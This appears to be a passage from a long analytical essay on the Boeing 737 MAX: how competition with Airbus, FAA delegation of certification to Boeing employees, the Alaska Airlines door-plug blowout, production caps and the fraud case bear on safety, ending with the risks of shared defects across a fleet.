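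Investigators disagreed about how much the pilots' actions mattered. According to AirlineRatings, the Indonesian investigators found that Boeing, the airline and the crew had all contributed to the first crash. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributed the second solely to MCAS. The American investigators had commented on a draft, and when the final report left their comments out, NTSB (2022) published them separately. NTSB (2023) raised further objections and repeated that the Ethiopian investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had played a greater role than the design.

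Better handling by the pilots might have saved either flight, as it had saved the one from Bali. But Boeing's safety case relied on pilots acting quickly and correctly, yet Boeing had not told them about the function they would have to stop. The Lion Air captain had more than 5,000 hours on 737s and still did not work out what was happening.

### How much rivalry explains

In a market with two makers, an airline that leaves Boeing goes to Airbus. It then trains its pilots and stocks spare parts for Airbus jets, which makes it expensive to win back. Boeing's leaders saw this happening with a customer that had bought only Boeing jets for years, and they reversed their plans within about six months of Albaugh's speech. This is strong evidence that rivalry caused Boeing to re-engine the 737 in 2011 instead of waiting for a new aircraft.

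The evidence that competition with Airbus shaped the later decisions is weaker. The training objective came from what 737 operators wanted, and Boeing had more reason to satisfy them when Airbus was offering an alternative. The 2013 minutes link that objective to how Boeing described MCAS. Boeing's decision to have MCAS rely on a single sensor is harder to attribute to competition, because the aircraft already carried two. Comparing their readings might have required a new warning for pilots when the sensors disagreed, and therefore more training, but this is only an inference.

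The tanker complicates the explanation further. Boeing had competed with Airbus's parent company for that contract and won, yet it gave the tanker a more cautious version of MCAS than the MAX. One difference may be that the US Air Force set detailed requirements for its aircraft, whereas hundreds of airlines were buying the MAX as a near-replacement for a plane they already had.

### Certification rules, management and engineering error

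Some critics blame the rules for certifying aircraft derived from older designs. When a manufacturer significantly changes an approved design, the affected parts must meet current standards, but the manufacturer can seek exceptions, including where compliance would be impractical. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that this process dealt well enough with individual changes but did not adequately assess their combined effects or how pilots would cope with them.

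Experts disagree about whether certifying the MAX as a new type would have helped. A committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation asked this in nearly all its interviews and reported that the experts consistently said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new type would have had to meet modern standards for crew alerts. The engineer is probably right about the alerts, but a new certificate would not have guaranteed a sound safety analysis. Boeing's 787 was an entirely new type, and regulators grounded it in 2013 after battery failures. The NTSB found that Boeing had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had missed the omission.

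The rules and the rivalry probably both contributed to Boeing's decision in 2011 to drop its plan for a new aircraft and update the 737 again. Boeing had been selling updated 737s for decades, so the rules alone do not explain that decision, but they made the updated version cheaper and quicker to approve when Boeing was in a hurry.

Another explanation starts with Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president. He said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Current and former employees told the House committee that costs and schedules gradually came to matter more than engineering. The economist William Lazonick calculated that Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019.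 The total is about six times Aboulafia's estimate for a new airliner, so Boeing could probably have afforded one.

These figures do not show that different managers would have chosen differently, because a new aircraft would still have arrived years after the A320neo. The employees who contacted investigators after the two crashes are also unlikely to represent the whole workforce. If the explanation is right, the 1997 merger affected safety mainly by bringing those managers to Boeing, and less by removing a competitor.

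Engineering error also explains part of what went wrong. The engineer who thought MCAS would shut down after a sensor fault was wrong. The MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Such mistakes also happen without a race against a competitor. The faulty rudder valve behind the 737 crashes of the 1990s was part of a 1960s design, from a time when airlines could choose among more manufacturers.

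However, error does not explain why Boeing had a plan for describing MCAS to outsiders, or why it kept the ten-second test result to itself. Competition explains the pressure to avoid extra training better than it explains the mistakes in the software. That pressure made the mistakes more dangerous, because pilots who had practised an MCAS failure in a simulator would have had a better chance of surviving one.

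### Why Airbus did not have the same problem

Airbus was in the same rivalry and also chose to put new engines on an old model, but its A320neo has had no comparable pair of crashes. Competition between two firms therefore does not inevitably lead to an aircraft like the MAX.

Airbus was in a better position than Boeing, however. The A320, which Airbus designed in the 1980s, stands higher off the ground than the 737, so larger engines fitted under its wings more easily. Airbus also launched its new model almost nine months earlier, which left Boeing trying to catch up. The comparison suggests that rivalry is most dangerous for the firm that is behind and has the harder engineering problem. But two companies are too few to separate these causes from differences in how well each one was run.

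### What one maker or three might have done

Without a competitor, Boeing would have had little reason to hurry. It could have kept selling the 737NG, which did not have MCAS, until a new aircraft was ready. Albaugh's remarks in January 2011 suggest that Boeing wanted to do roughly that. But a monopolist's new model mainly takes sales from its old one, so Boeing might have kept postponing the expense of developing a replacement. It could also have re-engined the 737 simply because that was cheaper. Airlines with no other supplier would then have found it harder to insist on better cockpit warnings.

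A third maker might have reduced the damage from one bad design by taking part of the market. But Boeing would then have had two rivals competing for American Airlines' business, so the pressure on it would not necessarily have eased. McDonnell Douglas would probably not have offered a new design either, because it had relied for years on updated versions of the DC-9 and DC-10.

McDonnell Douglas developed the DC-10 in a more competitive market, racing against Lockheed's similar TriStar. In 1972 a cargo door blew open on a DC-10 over Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables, but the crew landed the plane. The FAA accepted an informal agreement with the manufacturer to modify the doors instead of issuing an airworthiness directive. In 1974 the same failure brought down a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people, the same number as the two MAX crashes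 combined.

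## Manufacturers' employees certifying aircraft for the regulator

Some of the people who noticed weaknesses in MCAS, the flight-control software behind both 737 MAX crashes, were Boeing employees who also checked Boeing's work on behalf of the FAA. Most aviation regulators delegate some certification work to the industry. On the MAX, the FAA delegated much of this work without understanding how MCAS had changed.

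### Who does the checking

American law lets the FAA give certification work to qualified people outside the government. In 2009 the agency introduced Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which allows a company to do this work through a unit of its own employees. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), a report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, explains the arrangement. Employees in Boeing's unit, called "unit members," can inspect aircraft, issue airworthiness certificates and decide whether to accept parts that depart from the approved design. Engineers in the unit also judge whether a new design meets particular regulations. Boeing pays the unit members, but it must let them do the FAA's work without pressure from the rest of the company.

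The FAA still issues the type certificate. It also chooses which parts of the design its own engineers will check, audits the manufacturer's certification unit, and can take back work it has delegated.

Regulators delegate mainly because the manufacturer has the engineers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, the international panel that examined the 737 MAX's certification, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing's ODA had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each of the five Boeing airliner families it covered, and some of them were new engineers with little certification experience.

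### Why the FAA did not understand MCAS

A manufacturer writes certification plans that set out how it will show that a design meets the rules. The FAA initially let Boeing's ODA accept about 40% of the MAX's plans and delegated more as the project went on. It kept the safety documents related to MCAS at first, then delegated those too.

Boeing wrote many of its MAX documents as revisions of documents for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was spread across several of them. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, it did not add the change to the certification plans. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. The important assumptions were in internal Boeing papers. Some FAA staff had heard about MCAS, but the information was split among groups that were not in contact with each other.

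Boeing was using the stabilizer to change how the control column felt to the pilot, a use the regulations did not address. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have asked for a separate analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators.

Boeing's probability calculations also needed an independent check. Boeing classified one MCAS failure as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic", so it had to show a probability of no more than one in ten million. It multiplied the system's failure rate by one in a thousand, its estimate of how often the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions. A failure rate of one in ten thousand would then meet the target. The review noted that this was not the industry's standard method. The calculation may have been defensible, but it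 made the safety case depend on an estimate of how pilots would fly, and the FAA was poorly placed to question it.

However, some of the weak assumptions came from the FAA. Its guidance for test pilots allowed one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react, and Boeing applied this to ordinary pilots. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees if a pilot took four seconds to respond and the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took ten. The review found no studies that supported the FAA's figures, and the three-second assumption dated from at least 1968. FAA engineers might therefore have accepted Boeing's reaction time even if they had done all the work themselves.

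The DOT Office of Inspector General's audit of the certification, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Under that process, both organisations could complete the required steps without anyone at the FAA examining MCAS as a whole.

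### Pressure on unit members

In 2016, while the FAA was certifying the MAX, Boeing surveyed employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. Of those who responded, 39% said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People who felt pressured may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained the results from a whistleblower.

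The House committee also documented four cases in which unit members did not pass important information about the MAX to the FAA. Besides the MCAS concerns, one unit member knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft on which the warning for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work, and did not report it. Not all of these omissions broke the rules. Under Boeing's procedures, unit members were supposed to try to resolve a problem inside the company before involving FAA experts. They could contact the FAA directly to clarify a technical point, but had to summarize the conversation for the ODA afterwards.

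Unit members who went to the FAA could not be sure that its managers would support them. FAA managers had, for example, overruled their own technical staff's objections about the Boeing 787's lightning protection. In a 2020 draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much and 49% did not expect it to address safety concerns.

### Letting the MAX keep flying

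The FAA made its most consequential decision after the Lion Air crash without delegation. On 7 November 2018 it ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if a faulty sensor made the aircraft pitch down, but the order did not mention MCAS. On 3 December FAA analysts estimated the risk of leaving the design uncorrected. FlightGlobal reports that they assumed 4,800 aircraft would eventually fly and 1% of crews would fail to follow the procedure. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the result as 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, or one every three years on average.

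The FAA allowed the MAX to keep flying while Boeing corrected the software. Steve Dickson, who became head of the agency the following year, told Congress that the estimated risk was unacceptable but that the FAA had already begun to act. Boeing said that its analysis agreed with the FAA's, and that it and the FAA had both considered the pilot instructions sufficient until the software was ready.

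This reasoning depends on how long the correction would take. If accidents had happened at the average rate of 15.4 in 45 years, the chance of at least one in the 97 days between the estimate and the Ethiopian Airlines crash would have been about 9%. The fleet was still far smaller than 4,800 aircraft, so the FAA's own assumptions implied an even lower chance. The crash makes a figure that low hard to believe, though one crash cannot prove the estimate wrong. The most doubtful assumption was that 99% of crews would respond correctly to a fault whose cause the FAA had not explained to them.

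Later reviews criticised the FAA's risk-assessment method more than the officials who used it. The inspector general found that the FAA had broadly followed its usual process, according to HSToday. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports that the FAA's guidance on these estimates was a decade old and that it had little measurable data on how pilots behave. A separate group of experts made 13 recommendations for improving the method. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 estimate with them, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

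### The 2020 act and the expert panel

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA to limit interference with unit members (the manufacturers' employees who do certification work for the agency) and to set up an expert panel on manufacturers' safety practices. Insurance Journal (2021) reports that Congress also strengthened staffing in the FAA division that oversees Boeing.

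The rules on interference took years to have much effect. In September 2022 the FAA told companies with an ODA to report unit members' allegations of pressure and resolve them promptly. Boeing had been taking almost six months to report each one. After it updated its procedures in June 2023, it reported them within seven days but often left out details the FAA needed. The DOT Office of Inspector General examined 34 allegations. The FAA had taken an average of 335 days to review Boeing's handling of 14 of them and close them, and the other 20 had been open for an average of more than 454 days.

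The expert panel reported in February 2024, with 15 findings and 31 recommendations about Boeing's safety culture, its safety management system and the FAA's ability to oversee that system. A safety management system is a set of procedures for finding hazards and reducing them before they cause an accident. Boeing had agreed to adopt one in a 2015 settlement with the FAA. The panel found that some employees thought the new system should run alongside Boeing's existing safety systems without disturbing them. The inspector general also found that, in practice, Boeing handled manufacturing faults in a quality system that did not feed into the safety management system, so staff looking for wider hazards were missing relevant evidence. The FAA had audited the safety management system once, in June 2021, and found no violations.

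### Who certifies each finished aircraft

The FAA also changed who certified aircraft as they left the factory. It stopped Boeing's unit members from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX on 26 November 2019, and for the 787 on 15 February 2022 because of production defects. FAA inspectors took over and scheduled the inspections in advance, so Boeing could no longer present an aircraft without notice and hurry the inspector to meet a delivery date.

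In August 2023 FAA managers asked to return the work to Boeing. One official said that aircraft quality had steadily improved. The inspector general analysed the official's own data and found that the average number of problems per 737 inspection had instead risen by 0.091 a month since December 2020, adding almost three problems per aircraft by July 2023. The FAA had done only three inspections of the 787. It had no written criteria for returning the authority, and the managers who made the request did not know about the open allegations of pressure.

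A panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight on 5 January 2024, before senior officials had approved the request. Boeing workers had opened the panel so that damaged rivets could be replaced, and a photograph taken after they closed it showed that retaining bolts were missing in three places. The aircraft was about two months old, and the FAA had issued its airworthiness certificate. The cabin wall would probably have hidden those places by the final inspection. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, said it was time to re-examine delegation, and the FAA considered asking an independent third party to oversee Boeing's inspections.

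Instead, the FAA returned the authority in stages. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that the two made comparable findings about production quality over eight months, and it restored Boeing's authority for both models from 20 July 2026.

Alternating weeks with Boeing's inspectors gave the FAA a much better test than it had in 2023, because both groups inspected aircraft from the same factories over the same period. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing their results with its own, and they may be less strict now that the comparison is over. The FAA also gave no figures in its announcement, so outsiders cannot tell how large a difference the test could have detected. The trial covered only the inspection of finished aircraft, so it provides no evidence about whether unit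 members would challenge a design like MCAS.

### The last two MAX models

The FAA took a larger part in certifying the smallest and largest versions of the MAX. When it approved the 737-7 on 3 August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. It required changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerting system and the engine anti-ice system. On 20 October it approved the 737-10, which has an improved angle-of-attack system. Boeing (2026) said the 737-10 programme involved nearly 1,000 test flights.

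These approvals show that the FAA can examine the critical parts of a Boeing design more closely without ending delegation. They also took a long time. The FAA said its review of the 737-7 lasted almost a decade, although redesigning parts such as the anti-ice system caused some of the delay.

### The case for delegation

View from the Wing, an aviation blog, argues that the government would have to build "a second Boeing" to do all the work itself, and that FAA staff are more useful when they examine critical design decisions than when they repeat routine inspections. The Joint Authorities Technical Review largely agreed, concluding that even extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays closely involved. It noted that American airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more than ten years under this system.

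Direct government inspection has its own weaknesses. The FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, against a required minimum of 54, yet production problems persisted. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes. FAA inspectors usually worked weekday day shifts, often chose to audit processes they already knew, and kept no full record of which ones they had covered. Boeing disclosed 63% of the roughly 1,100 violations that the FAA dealt with in those years. It had an incentive to report them promptly, since doing so can spare a company a fine, but its employees were also in the factory every day.

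The blog is less convincing when it argues that the FAA would probably have accepted the assumptions behind MCAS anyway. That may be true of the assumed reaction time, which came from the FAA's own guidance. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which had seen the certification documents, concluded that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The blog also argues that Boeing has the strongest incentive to build safe aircraft because failures cost it tens of billions of dollars. Boeing had the same incentive when it designed the MAX, but the distant risk of huge losses did not outweigh the immediate cost of extra pilot training.

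### Whether concentration makes the FAA dependent

Manufacturers' employees were certifying aircraft for the regulator before Boeing and Airbus became a duopoly. View from the Wing dates the practice to 1956, when several American companies built airliners. The FAA also deferred to a manufacturer in 1972, when the market was more competitive than it is now, by accepting McDonnell Douglas's informal promise to modify the DC-10's cargo doors.

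The FAA depends on manufacturers' employees mostly because aircraft are complex. The people who design a flight-control system know more about it than any outsider, whether their company has one competitor or ten. Having few manufacturers lets the FAA keep a permanent office for Boeing and build up years of knowledge about the company, whereas with ten it would have to divide its engineers among ten sets of designs. The FAA made poor use of this advantage by giving the office so few experienced engineers.

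Concentration makes independent experts harder to find. An American engineer who has worked on the flight controls of a large modern airliner has probably worked for Boeing or one of its suppliers. After the crashes, the FAA found outside help, including foreign regulators and a separate board that reviewed the MCAS redesign. But it had to search around the world, and the international team still lacked the maintenance expertise to judge whether mechanics' training was adequate.

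The FAA may also have given Boeing's unit more authority than other companies' units. The international team had the impression that the FAA did not often let the others accept certification plans, though the team did not compare them all. Boeing's importance to American aviation could explain the difference, but so could its size and long experience, since few other companies could staff a unit of 1,500 people. Either way, adding another manufacturer would not have given the FAA the engineers it lacked when Boeing redesigned MCAS in 2016.

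## Penalising a manufacturer that airlines cannot replace

An airline that loses confidence in Boeing can buy large jets only from Airbus, which has already sold about a decade's production. Airlines therefore have little power to punish Boeing for a serious failure, but governments have more. Since the two 737 MAX crashes, regulators have grounded Boeing's aircraft and limited how many it may build, and American prosecutors have charged the company with fraud.

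### The queue for a new aircraft

Airbus had 9,310 aircraft on order at the end of September 2026, according to CAPA's *Airbus reports 547 commercial aircraft deliveries, 1174 gross orders for 9M2026* (2026). Boeing had 6,979 a month later, including 4,654 of the 737 family, according to Boursorama's *Boeing a livré 524 avions sur dix mois* (2026). Boeing delivered 395 MAXs in the first ten months of 2026, and at that pace would need almost ten years to build the 737s already on order.

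An airline that switched its order from Boeing to Airbus would not get its aircraft any sooner, because it would have to wait behind Airbus's existing customers. Airbus plans to raise production of the A320 family to 75 a month. Even at that rate, replacing every 737 on order would take more than five years, on top of the time needed to fill Airbus's existing orders.

Large buyers often order from both Airbus and Boeing. In October 2026 the leasing company Avolon ordered 140 Boeing 737 MAXs and, according to CAPA's *Airbus reports 202 commercial aircraft orders and 74 deliveries for Oct-2026* (2026), 75 A320neo-family jets. Boeing had its best October for net orders since 1997, with no cancellations, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Les livraisons d’avions commerciaux de Boeing en baisse conséquente en octobre* (2026). These orders show that buyers want delivery slots, but they are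 weak evidence of how buyers rate Boeing's workmanship.

Boeing did lose business in China, whose regulator was the first to ground the MAX and did not let it fly again until 2023. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* reports that major Chinese airlines have ordered or committed to about 700 Airbus jets since July 2022. Boeing went nearly a decade without a large Chinese order, until May 2026, when China agreed to buy 200 aircraft. Politics may explain as much of that gap as safety does. China made the commitment during a visit by President Trump, and Boeing orders have also been part of American trade agreements with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and South Korea.

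Boeing's share of deliveries fell much further than its order book did. In 2024 Boeing delivered 348 aircraft (CAPA, *Boeing reports 165 commercial aircraft orders and 57 deliveries for Sep-2026*, 2026) and Airbus delivered 766 (Le Journal de l'Aviation, *Airbus sold 112 new commercial aircraft in October*, 2025), which gave Boeing 31% of the combined total. Its share recovered to 46% in the first ten months of 2026. The drop was mostly due to trouble in Boeing's factories, including a strike, and customers were still waiting when production picked up.

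### What the grounding cost

The 20-month grounding of the MAX cost Boeing far more than any fine. In January 2020, with ten months of the grounding still to come, Boeing estimated the cost at more than $18 billion. About $8 billion of that was compensation for airlines, and the rest came from slowing and then stopping production. The estimate was already more than twice the roughly $7 billion that Boeing had saved, on Aboulafia's estimates, by re-engining the 737.

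Despite a loss so large that it should have made any manufacturer more careful, Boeing delivered a MAX with four bolts missing less than four years after the model returned to service.

### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a panel known as a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 (one of the MAX models) as the aircraft climbed through about 14,800 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. The two seats nearest the hole were empty. The pilots landed safely, and eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries.

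NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) explains how the plug came loose. Twelve fittings on the plug's edges rest behind pads on the door frame, which stop it from moving outwards. Four bolts stop it from sliding up and clear of the pads. The bolts were missing, so vibration and flexing moved the plug up by fractions of an inch over several flights until it came free. According to a Boeing engineering review, either of the two lower bolts alone would have held it.

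The trouble began on 1 September 2023, when Boeing workers in Renton, Washington, found five faulty rivets beside the plug. Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the fuselage, was responsible for the repair. On 6 September a mechanic working for Spirit recorded that he had replaced the rivets, but Boeing's inspectors found that someone had only painted over them. The mechanic later said he had confused the aircraft with another one. Boeing and Spirit were still trying to resolve the repair problem almost two weeks later, while the aircraft moved along the production line.

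Replacing the rivets meant opening the plug and taking out its bolts. Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which would have listed the parts to put back and called for an inspection afterwards. On 17 September, someone noted in the production log that workers had to write this record before opening the plug. Somebody opened it the next day without writing the record, while the only member of the door team with experience of the job was on leave. Somebody closed it on 19 September, when nobody from the door team was on duty. None of the workers who spoke to investigators said they knew who had opened or closed the plug.

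An inspector approved the area on 20 September by checking that the rivet paperwork was complete. She did not look at the aircraft, and the cabin wall already covered the plug.

Boeing had known for years that its workers struggled with removal records. The instructions ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. Boeing revised them 11 times between 2013 and 2023. From 2018 to 2023, the instructions featured in 16 regulatory cases, of which Boeing reported nine and the FAA raised seven. The FAA accepted each of Boeing's corrections, but the problem continued.

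The FAA had five inspectors on the 737 production line. In the year to September 2023, its audits at Renton recorded 68 apparent violations, none of which mentioned the removal instructions. The agency usually destroyed enforcement records five years after closing a case, which made it harder to see that the same fault kept recurring. The NTSB named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause and the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said in the board's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that the problems "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA".

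The earlier grounding may have made such a mistake more likely. Before 2018, Boeing was building about 52 of its 737s a month. After the crashes it cut production and stopped replacing workers who left, and many older employees left during the pandemic. When it began hiring again in 2022, many of the new workers had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme told the NTSB that about half of its employees used to have more than ten years' experience, compared with 25% or 30% after the accident. Boeing did not assess the risks of relying on a less experienced workforce.

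Nobody can separate the effects of the grounding from those of the pandemic. But halting a factory long enough to punish its owner can also drive away the people who know how to build the product, and the manufacturer may then rush to make up for lost sales. In November 2026 Boeing announced that it would cut about 2,500 jobs in its airliner division, because production was rising more slowly than it had expected.

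### Limiting how many aircraft Boeing could build

The day after the accident, the FAA grounded 737-9s with door plugs until airlines had inspected them. The order covered 171 aircraft, and airlines had finished almost all the inspections by the end of the month. The FAA then capped Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 a month. Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production to 42 planes* (2025) calls the cap unprecedented. Mike Whitaker, who then ran the agency, said it would remain until Boeing had resolved its problems.

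A production cap is a suitable penalty for a manufacturer with a long order book. Boeing has a buyer for every 737 it can make, and deliveries bring in much of its revenue, so the FAA could delay that income without fining the company. The FAA could raise the limit as the factory improved, which gave Boeing a reason to fix its problems quickly. Airlines kept receiving new aircraft, but more slowly than they wanted, so they bore part of the penalty too.

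The FAA raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025, after its inspectors reviewed the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). It approved 47 a month in May 2026. Boeing had tested its system at that rate before the final review, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*.

The cap of 38 aircraft a month probably cost Boeing less than its length suggests. According to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*, production in 2024 was well below the cap because of investigations and a machinists' strike that stopped work for almost eight weeks. Boeing reached the cap only in the second quarter of 2025, a few months before the FAA raised it. If Boeing could have built 42 a month in those months, the cap held back four aircraft a month. At Moody's estimate of the profit on each MAX, that delayed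 $48 million to $60 million of profit a month. By October 2026 a shortage of wings was making it hard for Boeing to sustain 47 a month, and it did not expect to reach 52 before the second half of 2027.

The limit did give Boeing time to change how it worked. Boeing and the FAA agreed on six measures of the factory's condition, including the share of employees proficient in their jobs, the hours spent on rework, and the number of unfinished jobs when an aircraft leaves final assembly. An aircraft must now reach set milestones before it moves to the next position, unless managers have assessed the risk and planned for it. Boeing also kept buying parts at the earlier rate, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA approuve la cadence à 47 Boeing 737 MAX par mois* (2026), and the stock it built up made it easier to increase production to 47 aircraft a month.

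Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive since 2024, says that under present safety and quality procedures, the Renton factory cannot build the 57 aircraft a month Boeing once hoped for. He has an interest in making those procedures sound strict, but Boeing has opened another production line in Everett, partly to make room for them. The procedures therefore appear to have reduced how fast Boeing can build aircraft at Renton.

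### The fraud case

In September 2025, the FAA also proposed a $3.1 million fine for safety violations around the time of the accident. That is roughly a quarter of the profit from one MAX, based on Moody's figures. Federal law limits how much the FAA can charge for each violation, so the small amount does not prove the agency was lenient.

The criminal case concerned what Boeing had told the FAA about MCAS, the software involved in both crashes. In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and complied with anti-fraud laws. The agreement was to last three years, and the door plug blew out two days before it was due to end.

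In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had breached the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. Paul Cassell, a lawyer for families of the crash victims, writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* that the judge thought the deal was not in the public interest.

Under a new agreement in May 2025, the department would drop the charge, sparing Boeing a conviction, and Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion. According to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP, the money covered fines, compensation for the families, and safety and quality work inside Boeing. The total overstates the punishment because Boeing would spend some of it on its own operations.

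Prosecutors said a jury might acquit Boeing. They had some reason to worry, because a Texas jury had acquitted the company's former chief technical pilot of related charges in 2022. Judge O'Connor had called Boeing's offence the "deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history", and according to Cassell, he did not think the new agreement served the public interest either. But he dismissed the charge in November 2025. He found that prosecutors had not acted in bad faith, and that precedent did not let him block the dismissal merely because he disagreed with them.

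Some of the families appealed, arguing that prosecutors had failed to consult them properly. Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 other families supported the deal. On 31 March 2026 three judges of the Fifth Circuit unanimously rejected the appeal. They held that the complaint about the 2021 agreement no longer mattered, because Boeing's breach had released the government from it, and that a video call with the families in May 2025 had met the duty to consult them on the new agreement. Cassell points out that in 2023 the same court had called the families' challenge to the first agreement premature. Curley (2026) reports that in May 2026 the court refused to rehear the case, saying it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal. The court did not rule on whether the penalty was severe enough.

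Shareholders had no more success with a suit over the board's oversight of the company, which a court dismissed in August 2026.

### Whether being hard to replace protected Boeing

Boeing lost tens of billions of dollars and replaced its chief executive after the crashes and again after the door-plug accident. In late 2026 it was still building fewer 737s than before the first crash. But its customers kept their orders, and it remained one of only two companies that could supply them.

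It is harder to show that officials went easier on Boeing because airlines needed it. Prosecutors said they made the 2025 agreement because they risked losing at trial. They had been ready to accept a guilty plea a year earlier, when Boeing was just as hard to replace, and the Justice Department's leadership changed in between. American prosecutors also make agreements of this kind with companies that have many competitors, so the outcome alone doesn't reveal their motives.

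The production cap fits the idea better. If there had been ten manufacturers, the FAA could have stopped a factory completely and let the others supply its customers. Because there were only two, stopping Boeing would have left airlines short of aircraft for years, so a limit that kept production going was more practical. That may have affected the FAA's decision, but its stated purpose was to make Boeing put quality ahead of speed, and a cap could achieve that however many manufacturers there were.

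The long grounding of the MAX is the best evidence that regulators can act against such a company. But fewer than 400 MAXs were in service when the grounding began in March 2019, about as many as Boeing delivered in the first ten months of 2026. Grounding the model now would remove many times more aircraft from service, and Airbus could not quickly replace them because it is already short of engines for the jets it has sold.

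## One defect across thousands of aircraft: engines and flight-control software

A defect shared by every aircraft of one type can ground them all at once, which would stop an entire fleet built to a single design. A mixed fleet could keep its other types flying, but it has more designs that can have defects.

### The arithmetic of shared defects

Suppose airlines fly 600 aircraft, and each design has a 5% chance per year of revealing a defect that makes regulators ground the whole type. The airlines could fly one design, or three designs with 200 aircraft each. In the table, defects in different designs are assumed to be independent.

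| | One design | Three designs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number grounded per year | 30 | 30 |
| Standard deviation | about 131 | about 75 |
| Chance of any grounding | 5% | about 14% |
| Chance of losing all 600 | 5% | 0.0125% |

The standard deviation measures how far the number of aircraft grounded in a year typically differs from the average. For *N* aircraft split equally among *k* designs, each with probability *p* of a grounding, it is *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*). Moving from one design to three therefore divides it by √3. Groundings become more frequent but smaller, and the whole fleet is grounded only if all three designs are grounded in the same year, which has a probability of 0.05³.

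Airlines can also cope with smaller groundings more easily. If spares and rescheduling can make up for 100 grounded aircraft, the average shortfall is 25 aircraft with a single design and about 16 with three.

A single design has an advantage when defects are discovered through accidents. If every defect causes one dangerous failure before engineers find it, three designs will have three times as many such failures on average. With one design, engineers can learn from the first failure and correct all 600 aircraft. They may also learn sooner. If each aircraft makes five flights a day, a fault that appears once in a million flights would take about 11 months to show up in a fleet of 600 and almost three years in a fleet of 200. Passengers might therefore be safer with one design, even though three would give airlines a steadier supply of aircraft.

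Different designs may also share parts. Suppose a common supplier has a 1% chance each year of delivering a fault that grounds all three designs, while the total risk to each design stays at 5%. The chance of grounding all 600 aircraft then rises about eightyfold, from 0.0125% to about 1%. In practice, Airbus and Boeing both use CFM engines. CFM's current and older engines together power three-quarters of the single-aisle jets in service, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Futuristic design or stability?*

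### Contaminated metal in the geared turbofan

Airlines buying an A320neo can choose CFM's LEAP engine or Pratt & Whitney's PW1100G, a geared turbofan. Its gearbox saves fuel by letting the large front fan turn more slowly than the turbine that drives it. The defect that grounded hundreds of these aircraft was in the metal of other engine parts.

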